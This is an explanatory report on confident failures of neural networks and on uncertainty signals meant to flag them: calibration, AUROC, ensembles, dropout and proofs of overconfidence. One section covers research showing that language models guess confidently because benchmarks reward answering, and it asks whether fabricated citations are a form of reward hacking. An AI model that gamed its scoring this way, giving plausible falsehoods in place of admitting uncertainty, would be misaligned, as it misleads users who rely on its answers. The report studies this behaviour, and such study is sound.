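# Sudden, confident failures of deep neural networks, and whether uncertainty signals can detect them in advance

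## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers run it on a large set of examples with known answers, called the training data, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs mostly match those answers. A network often has millions or billions of weights. Its accuracy is the percentage of correct answers it gives on examples held back from training. Deep neural networks now read medical scans, help to steer cars and, as large language models, write text and code. Many are very accurate, but some of those still make mistakes that seem bizarre given their accuracy, with no outward sign that anything has gone wrong.

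*Capsa* (Lolla, Elistratov and colleagues, 2023) claims that large networks suffer "sudden, unexpected, and often catastrophic failures", especially in challenging situations. As a remedy, it proposes wrapping an existing network in extra machinery so that each prediction comes with numbers estimating how far to trust it. The paper calls this risk-awareness. This report uses "warning signal" to mean any number that a system computes alongside an output and that should be high when the output is likely to be wrong.

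The paper, from a 2022 workshop on machine learning for autonomous driving, lists its authors' affiliation as Themis AI, a company whose product is also named Capsa. According to MIT News' *Teaching AI models what they don't know*, the company was founded in 2021 by Daniela Rus, Alexander Amini and Elaheh Ahmadi, who all co-wrote the paper. In that article, Amini makes a stronger claim than the paper does, saying that with the product, "any AI can forecast and predict its own failures, before they happen". The company's commercial interest does not make the paper's claim false, but the paper assumes the failures occur, citing other work, and its experiments test only the remedy, so both the failures and the remedy need evidence from elsewhere.

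### From scores to confidence

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats, chickens and dogs. Most of its layers turn the pixels into features, which are numbers summarising whatever aspects of an image proved useful in training for telling the classes apart. The last layer adds up the features with a different set of weights for each class, which gives one score per class. These scores are the logits. They can be negative and they do not sum to anything in particular, so a final step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

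pᵢ = exp(oᵢ) / (exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + … + exp(oₖ))

Here oᵢ is the logit of class i and k is the number of classes. In an example from the *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, the logits for one photograph are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which sum to about 13.09. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the network predicts "chicken" with a probability of 69%.

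The probabilities always sum to one over the classes on the list, so none is left for "none of these". They depend only on the differences between logits, which the exponential magnifies. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91% (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, 2016).

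The largest probability can be read as confidence because of how the network is trained. Training penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class. The penalty is 0.37 if the photograph above shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. *Dive into Deep Learning* also considers a blurry photograph of a garment that has a 60% chance of being a shirt and a 40% chance of being a T-shirt. The average penalty is lowest when the network outputs 0.6 and 0.4. In the ideal case, then, training rewards probabilities that match the true chances. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) accordingly treats the probability of the chosen class as the network's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

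The same penalty can also encourage overconfidence, because widening the gap between logits lowers the penalty even after the answer is correct. Doubling the three logits above raises the probability of "chicken" from 0.69 to 0.90, though the photograph and the answer are the same. A network that already classifies all its training examples correctly can therefore keep inflating its confidence. Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of a 110-layer image network was well above its accuracy, while the two had matched closely in an older 5-layer network. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found later families of image models that were both accurate and well calibrated.

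A language model applies the same softmax to its whole vocabulary once for each token (a word or piece of a word). One can multiply the token probabilities to get a probability for a complete answer, or ask the model to state how sure it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that either measure can be well calibrated while the other is poorly calibrated. Confidence here means the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being right, whether calculated from token probabilities or stated by the model.

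### Sudden, confident, catastrophic, unexpected

The claim runs four properties together, and each can occur without the rest.

A failure is sudden when a small change in the input turns a right answer into a wrong one. Imagine a cat-and-dog classifier that gives a cat photograph 0.51 for "cat", and 0.51 for "dog" once somebody brightens a few pixels. That is as sudden as can be, but the confidence is minimal, nobody is hurt, and anyone who saw the 0.51 would have half expected it. Suddenness looks more worrying when confidence comes with it. Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification*, rotated an image of the digit 1 and watched the softmax output. At small angles the network was right and confident. Between 70 and 100 degrees it classified the image confidently as a 7, and between 110 and 130 degrees confidently as a 5. (Still harmless,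 of course.)

A confident failure is a wrong output whose confidence is as high as that of the model's correct outputs. It need not be sudden or surprising. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. The classifier has no class for airplanes, so its answer is predictably wrong, and it may also be confident if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) measures such cases with a "silent failure rate", the share of all errors that a classifier makes at a confidence of 0.8 or more. This fixed cut-off is convenient, but it ignores how confident the model is when it is correct. If a model gave 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.85 to every wrong one, its silent failure rate would be 100%, even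 though a threshold of 0.9 would catch every error without flagging any correct answers.

Whether a failure is catastrophic depends on its consequences, which depend on how the network is used. Sensoy and colleagues cite a fatal 2016 collision in which, by their account, a car's vision system mistook a truck for bright sky. The same mistake in a photo album would be harmless. A failure can also be catastrophic when the network's confidence is low. For example, a diagnostic network might give its leading diagnosis a confidence of only 0.40, and hospital software might discard that number and print only the diagnosis.

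Sensoy and colleagues use "risk" to mean how harmful an error would be, and they define a table that scores the harm for every pairing of true class and predicted class. The risk measures of Lolla and colleagues don't include harm. They estimate how unreliable a prediction is, so even a perfect signal of this kind would show that an output is probably wrong without showing whether the error was trivial or fatal.

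"Unexpected" describes people's forecasts more than it describes networks. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows an ordinary, unaltered photograph of a frog that an image classifier gets wrong. The classifier is 93.7% accurate on such photographs, so about six errors in every hundred are expected, but nobody looking at the frog would have predicted that it would be one of them. A failure can surprise people because its kind was more common than they thought, or only because they couldn't tell which input the network would get wrong.

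### Hard inputs and unfamiliar inputs

"Challenging" is ambiguous too. The model often gets a hard input wrong, whether or not the input resembles the training data. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data, for example an object of a class absent from that data. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the training inputs and the inputs the model receives in use.

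The frog image is hard to classify even though it is in distribution. An image can also be out of distribution and still easy to classify. When Guérin and colleagues brightened their test photographs in steps, accuracy fell from 0.937 to 0.804, 0.552 and finally 0.379. Yet even at the strongest setting, the network correctly labelled one badly overexposed cat, an image far from anything in the training set. The definition is also hard to apply to this series, because no step clearly marks where an image stops being in distribution.

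When an object belongs to an unknown class, every answer the classifier can give is wrong. When the brightness, fog or camera changes, the classifier may still label an unfamiliar image correctly. A monitor that rejects whatever looks unfamiliar would reject the cat, which the classifier labeled correctly, and accept the frog, which it mislabeled. Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should be graded on whether it catches errors. Li and colleagues also distinguish doubt about which label fits from doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. Lolla and colleagues group underrepresented examples, examples that are hard to learn and out-of-distribution data under epistemic uncertainty, so a method that does well on one of these still has to be tested on the others.

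### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with frequency. Of a hundred answers that it gives at 80%, about eighty should be right. Formally, for every value p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

The expected calibration error estimates how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy, with zero being a perfect score. To calculate it, researchers sort the model's answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

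Discrimination is the ability of a warning signal to rank wrong outputs above right ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as one half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. When confidence is the only signal, lower confidence counts as a higher warning.

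A model that reports a confidence of 0.9 on every input and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish its failures from its successes. On 1,000 inputs, it gets 900 right and 100 wrong. All 90,000 pairs of one failure and one success are tied at 0.9, so the AUROC is 0.5. An operator who reviews every answer below 0.8 will review none of them, and one who reviews every answer below 0.95 will review all 1,000.

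The reverse is also possible. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) imagine scores that sit just above one half for positive cases and just below for negative ones. A similar example for confidence is a model that reports 0.51 whenever it is right and 0.49 whenever it is wrong. These numbers are very poor probability estimates, but they make a perfect alarm because a threshold of 0.50 catches every failure without flagging any correct answers.

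The constant-confidence model is artificial, but some measurements come close to it. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) covers 17,420 judgements by 13 language models about answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions. Confidence averaged 0.005 higher for correct judgements than for incorrect ones. In 21 of the 52 model-dataset pairs, confidence was higher when the model was wrong.

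Older image classifiers were much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones by confidence, even when their confidence in the wrong answers was misleadingly high. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments on handwritten digits, wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%, but the AUROC was 0.97 because right answers usually had even higher confidence. On small colour photographs in ten classes, wrong answers had an average confidence of 80% and the AUROC was 0.93.

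Calibration is also a property of a whole set of answers, so overconfidence on some can cancel out underconfidence on others. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A test set with enough easy questions could make such a model look calibrated even though it was overconfident on the hard ones, where failures cluster. Usage of the term also varies, and *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for what this report calls discrimination.

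A warning signal is usually used for abstention, which means declining to answer or act, or handing the case to a person or a fallback system. Guo and colleagues suggest that a car whose camera network has low confidence should rely more on its other sensors, and that a diagnostic system should pass the patient to a doctor. Abstention also withholds some correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. The model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The paper finds that published AUROCs for language models on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

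A high AUROC can also make a signal look more useful than it is when failures are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier made 169 errors in 10,000 answers. Suppose an alarm caught 90% of the errors and went off for only 10% of the correct answers. It would flag 152 errors and about 983 correct answers, so fewer than one alarm in seven would mark an actual error.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

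Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Lolla and colleagues find it in a standard set of clothing pictures, where some sleeveless tops are labeled "shirt" and others "T-shirt/top" with no visible difference, so the label is uncertain even for familiar images. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could remove it.

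But more data can remove epistemic uncertainty only if it comes from the right place, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Suppose a hidden switch is set to 0 or 1 with equal chance. All the training data come from a place A, where labels are coin flips regardless of the switch. At another place, B, the label equals the switch. The best possible model can only give each label at B a probability of one half, and a billion more examples from A would not change that. A single example from B would reveal the setting. The uncertainty is ignorance rather than noise, because someone who knew the setting would be certain of the label at B.

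The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not firm. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that the uncertainty in a coin toss counts as aleatoric until somebody measures the coin's motion, and then part of it turns out to have been epistemic. Published definitions also conflict. *Position* (2025) describes a case where only two candidate models remain, each completely certain and each contradicting the other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among candidates, but close to zero if it means the range of candidates still open. The terms remain useful for choosing a response, because a person can look at an ambiguous case, while a gap in learning calls for new training data or a search for the missing facts. But a number labeled "epistemic" still has to be tested on whether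 it finds errors.

### What "in advance" can mean

Amini's phrase "before they happen" fits three different achievements.

Before deployment, testers do not yet have the inputs the network will receive. They can forecast a failure rate, or list conditions, such as glare or rare diseases, under which the rate rises. For example, if a network gets six of every hundred test inputs wrong, testers can forecast a similar failure rate in use, but not which inputs will fail. The accuracy of the forecast depends on how closely the test resembles later use.

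To be useful before someone acts on a single input, a signal needs discrimination, the ability to separate that case from others. The warning can come after the network has produced its answer, as long as nobody has relied on it yet. For language models, the timing makes a large difference. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares models' stated confidence before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, the AUROC was 0.500 before, no better than chance, and 0.791 after. A signal that works only once the answer exists can still stop a bad answer from being used, but it can't save the computation of attempting problems that should be sent elsewhere.

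A robot or a language model takes many steps during a task, and an error may already have occurred when the warning comes. The aim is to intervene before the error causes harm, and detecting errors is not enough for this because some cause none. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) therefore computes separate AUROCs for detecting that an error is present and for predicting which errors will make the final answer wrong. A signal that rises equally for errors the model recovers from and those it doesn't can score 1 on detection and 0.5 on prediction.

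A warning also needs enough lead time, which is the interval between the warning and the harm it is meant to prevent. How much is enough depends on who or what must respond. Lolla and colleagues suggest that autonomous vehicles could yield control to a human when they expect poor performance. At 30 metres per second, a driver warned one second before a collision has 30 metres to look up, understand the situation and brake. An AUROC computed image by image doesn't measure lead time, so this warning would still count as a success.

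## Proofs that networks can be wrong with high confidence

Researchers can sometimes prove from a network's design or training that it will fail, without testing it. The best-known result for image classifiers concerns inputs far from the training data, and the best-known result for language models concerns facts that the training data do not settle.

### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common kind of classifier, give almost any input a confidence close to 100% once it is scaled up far enough. Scaling means multiplying every number in the input by the same factor.

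ReLU (rectified linear unit), applied between a network's layers, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Inputs that share the same on/off pattern form a region with flat sides. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many regions.

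Scaling an input by a growing factor t moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as t grows, and the logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds every other by a gap that grows linearly with t. The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1.

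Suppose there are two classes and the gap in the last region is 0.4t + 0.1. Confidence is then 1/(1 + exp(−gap)). At t = 1 the gap is 0.5 and the confidence is 0.62. At t = 10 the gap is 4.1 and the confidence is 0.984, and at t = 25 the gap is 10.1 and the confidence is 0.99996. Confidence rises because the input has moved further out, not because it looks more like a member of the class.

The proof covers networks with convolutional, residual and pooling layers, provided that everything in them is linear within each region. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region, and Hein and colleagues expect practically every normally trained network to meet this condition. "Almost any" input excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the fastest-growing logit. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant before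 the softmax, but the network still becomes overconfident at a larger t. If the constant is 10, the network in the example reaches a confidence of 0.99996 at about t = 252 instead of t = 25.

The theorem's most important condition is that the input can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. To test how far the effect reaches, the researchers scaled up random noise and looked for the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on small colour photographs in ten classes, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but when the researchers forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

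Some valid images therefore show the same effect, but they are harsh noise that no camera would produce. The theorem does not explain why a network misclassifies the frog described earlier, which is an ordinary photograph that resembles the training data. Confident errors on real images need other explanations, such as the argument that classifiers never learn features they do not need.

### What the remedies guarantee

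Not all classifiers are highly confident far from the data. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples, gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from all of them. They left open how to get a similar guarantee from a deep network.

The researchers instead proposed a change in training. Half of the images in each training batch are noise, and training penalises the network's confidence on them. A stronger version first searches near each noise image for the variant that makes the network most confident, then penalises confidence on that variant. On the ten-class photographs, both versions cut average confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten classes, and accuracy hardly changed. When the researchers searched for variants of noise that raised confidence,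 it reached 0.985 with the simpler version but only 0.112 with the stronger one.

Neither version comes with a guarantee for other inputs. The stronger one lowered the ten-class network's average confidence on pictures of house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263, but on photographs from a similar collection with 100 other classes, average confidence stayed at 0.764. The theorem also still applied. Scaled noise could still push the network to 99.9% confidence, though the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

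Another remedy is to give the network a "none of these" class. An ordinary extra class isn't guaranteed to work, because its logit also grows linearly and another class's logit can grow faster. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, by Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), solves this by computing the extra logit from the squares of the network's features, with positive weights, because a square eventually outgrows anything linear. They proved that, for any network with this design, the probability of an original class can't tend to 1 as the input moves outward. For ReLU networks, they also proved that "none of these" eventually becomes the most probable class in almost every direction.

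The extra class eventually takes over, but this can happen a long way out. If we add an extra class with logit 0.01t² − 5 to the two-class example, the network still gives the leading class a probability of 0.9998 at t = 25. The extra class overtakes it only at about t = 50, and by t = 60 the leading class's probability is down to 0.001. The point of takeover depends on training, for which Rashid and colleagues use a separate collection of unfamiliar images, and the theorem does not guarantee that it comes at a small enough t to cover the inputs that matter.

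They also point out that the original theorem doesn't apply to some networks. Layer normalisation, a step that most language models use, rescales a layer's features to a standard size, so the logits can't grow without bound. This limits the network's confidence, but the limit may still be very high.

### Errors that follow from pretraining

A different argument applies to language models. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text and produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech prove that a base model will produce some plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, even if its training text contains no errors.

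Generating valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid. A base model assigns a probability to every text, so it can serve as a classifier that accepts a text as valid when the probability is above some threshold. If that classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors.

To make this exact, the paper divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. It then imagines a test in which half the examples are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The bound is

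error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model puts on the accepted texts and the total the training distribution puts on them.

If the classifier accepts an error, the model must generate that error with probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so its probability in the model's output is at least twice its share of the test. The classifier can also reject valid texts. If δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability on rejected texts as the training distribution does. The model gives each rejected valid text a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together these texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

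Suppose a model must give the birthday of a person whose birthday never appears in its training data, and it assigns the same probability to each of the 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the test, for a misclassification rate of 0.5. Because no date is above the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

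The bound is useful only when errors far outnumber valid texts and δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because a model that put too much or too little probability on the accepted texts could lower its training penalty by rescaling. The proof takes the division into valid texts and errors as given. It extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, in which Kalai and Vempala reached a similar result for arbitrary facts. *Innovation* (2026) notes that their framework has no notion of truth beyond the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" by stating anything absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true.

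For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the 2025 paper estimates the error rate from how often facts recur. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items seen once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new, and the model can only guess on new items. The exact bound also subtracts δ, a small term for the number of wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With δ at zero and 20% of facts appearing once, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

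These proofs establish error, but not necessarily confident error. The model in the birthday example gives its answer a probability of 0.27%, far less than it would give a famous person's birthday. Anyone who saw that number would recognize the answer as a guess, but a reader of the output sees only a date. The bound also doesn't apply to every language model. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it isn't a calibrated model of text.

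### The incentive to guess

According to the paper, hallucinations survive post-training, even though a model can learn to abstain, because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday averages about 0.003 points. Of ten widely used benchmarks the paper reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one may give a little.

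The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A guess with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, while one with an 80% chance averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2.

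*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, shows how much the scoring matters. It compares two OpenAI models from 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, first with no stated scoring rule and then with an instruction to make a best guess. The score in the last column below deducts one point for each error.

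| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Net score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy when no rule is stated, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. The same paper tested a simple safeguard on four larger models, in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. For GPT-5, this raised the net score from 0.05 to 0.28 per question but lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

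*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the whole account, arguing that a language model does not choose between answering and abstaining. The paper claims that the model only computes the next token, and that incentives can change the style of its output but not the need to generate something. Models do work by computing the next token, but they can abstain by generating the tokens "I don't know". Changing the instruction cut GPT-5-mini's share of non-answers from 63.2% to 1.5%, which is hard to dismiss as a change in style.

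A narrower criticism seems stronger. The proof shows that guessing maximises the score on such tests, but not how much of any model's guessing comes from that incentive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study, notes that the 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes but does not separate them by experiment. The study is designed to compare questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply is different. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers some direct evidence that incentives matter. It rewarded models for abstaining during training, and moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

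Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts the mathematics but argues that the remedy would spoil ChatGPT for its users. The number of correct answers withheld in a simulation by Yona and colleagues gives this objection some support. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

### From possibility to frequency

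Proofs of this kind can show that confident errors are possible, or that some errors are unavoidable, under certain conditions, but not how often such errors happen in use. The ReLU theorem guarantees that a large enough factor exists but doesn't give its size. In the noise experiment, the median factor ranged from 1.5 to 28.1 across networks, even though the theorem applies equally to all of them.

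The bound for language models does give an error rate, but only a minimum, and only for base models that receive questions like those in their training data. The minimum is zero for the capitals of countries, which appear often in training data, and models rarely get them wrong. The minimum should also be low for references to books and articles, since most publications appear in several places, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. That explanation is compatible with the bound, but nobody could have used the bound to calculate how many references models would invent.

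## How warning signals are computed and acted on

The proofs do not show which inputs a particular network will get wrong, so engineers compute a warning signal for each input to catch individual errors. The signal can come from the network's ordinary output, disagreement among several networks, the input's distance from the training data, or extra outputs trained for this purpose.

### Signals from a single output

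For a classifier, the signal that takes the least computation is the largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline for other methods to beat. The network runs once, with no retraining, and the warning is one minus the largest probability. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, the warning is 0.31. The signal works if wrong answers get lower probabilities than right ones, even if all the probabilities are too high.

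Entropy takes every class into account:

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log k, when all k classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the same photograph has an entropy of 0.81 out of a possible 1.10. Entropy and the largest probability can rank inputs differently. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.95, while 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 0.69. If the probabilities are correct, the top answer is wrong 40% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, even though the first has higher entropy. In practice the difference may be small, since Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a measure closely related to entropy and got highly correlated results.

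A regression model predicts a quantity, such as the distance to an object, so it has no softmax. Mean and variance estimation gives it a second output. For each input the network predicts a value μ and a variance σ², and training minimises

½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

where y is the true value. Suppose the predicted distance is wrong by 2 metres. The penalty is 2.00 if the network gave a σ of 1 metre, 1.19 if it gave 2 metres and 1.51 if it gave 4. Training therefore rewards a σ that matches the typical size of the error on inputs of that kind. The method adds one output and still needs only one run, but it requires training with the new penalty and assumes that errors follow a normal distribution.

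Because the network learns σ² from noise in the training data, the signal mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, found that epistemic uncertainty rose on inputs unlike the training data, but aleatoric uncertainty did not. However, when Lolla and colleagues trained a depth-estimating network on indoor scenes, its predicted variance separated outdoor driving scenes from indoor ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Still, the penalty doesn't require σ² to rise on unfamiliar inputs, so an engineer can't count on it to detect them.

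### Signals from disagreement

Many sets of weights can fit the same training data about equally well, and the resulting networks may give different answers where the data provide little information. Bayesian methods use this disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In principle, they average over all possible weights, giving more influence to those more plausible given the data. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it.

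Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, which helps keep the network from fitting quirks of its training examples. Engineers normally switch all the units back on after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, instead leave dropout on, run the same input through the network T times and average the outputs to get a prediction. The variance of the T outputs serves as the warning signal. If five runs estimate a distance as 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 metres, the prediction is 20 and the variance is 2. The full formula also adds a constant for noise, which is the same for every input and so doesn't affect how inputs rank by uncertainty.

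This method, called Monte Carlo dropout, works on any network already trained with dropout. It takes T times as much computation, though the runs can happen in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani illustrate it with carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii. For a date far beyond the training period, an ordinary network confidently predicted an absurd value. With dropout left on, the prediction was still absurd but had a wide range of uncertainty.

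Gal and Ghahramani prove that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference in a certain statistical model. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, doubt this interpretation when engineers don't tune the dropout rate on the training data, because any sensible Bayesian answer has to depend on the data. They find it more plausible that the dropout runs act as a group of networks that share weights. If they are right, the variance between runs depends partly on a dropout rate that engineers chose for other reasons.

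Their alternative, the deep ensemble, consists of separate networks, five by default. Each trains on all the data but starts from different random weights and gets the examples in a different order. They also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, but this made the results worse. (A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.) For classification, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities. For regression, each member m predicts its own μₘ and σₘ², and the variance of the combined prediction is approximately

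(average of the σₘ²) + (variance of the μₘ)

The average of the predicted variances σₘ² is an estimate of the noise in the data, while the variance of the predicted means μₘ measures how much the networks disagree. An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much training, storage and computation as a single network. The method assumes that networks with different starting points will give different answers where the data do not determine the answer.

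### An ensemble that disagrees, and one that is wrong together

For a classifier, the usual way to measure disagreement is mutual information:

mutual information = H(average probabilities) − average of H(each member's probabilities)

The entropy of the members' average probabilities is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' entropies estimates the aleatoric part, and subtracting it from the total gives an estimate of the epistemic part. In the made-up example below, five members classify two photographs, each of a dog. Each cell lists the probabilities of cat, chicken and dog.

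| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Member 2 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Member 3 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Member 4 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Member 5 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Average | 0.40, 0.23, 0.37 | 0.972, 0.014, 0.014 |
| Total entropy | 1.072 | 0.147 |
| Average entropy | 0.443 | 0.145 |
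| Mutual information | 0.629 | 0.002 |

On photograph A, four members have an entropy of 0.394 and member 3 has 0.639, for an average of 0.443. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is much higher, 1.072, because the members are individually confident but favour different classes. The ensemble wrongly predicts "cat", but the mutual information of 0.629 is a clear warning. If all five members had given the probabilities 0.40, 0.23 and 0.37, the total entropy would still be 1.072 but the mutual information would be zero. That pattern suggests an ambiguous photograph rather than a gap in what the networks have learned.

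On photograph B the ensemble also answers "cat", with a confidence of 0.972 and almost no disagreement. All three measures are low, so none of them gives a warning. This can happen because the members have the same design and training data. If nearly every animal on a sofa in the training data was a cat, all five may have learned to associate sofas with cats, and would then all misclassify a dog on a sofa. Adding more members of the same kind probably wouldn't help.

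### Distance and reconstruction

Another approach is to check how much an input resembles the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure the resemblance in the network's features. They run the training examples through a finished classifier, record the features f(x) just before the last layer and compute the mean μ_c for each class c. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how widely the features vary and which ones vary together. The warning for a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

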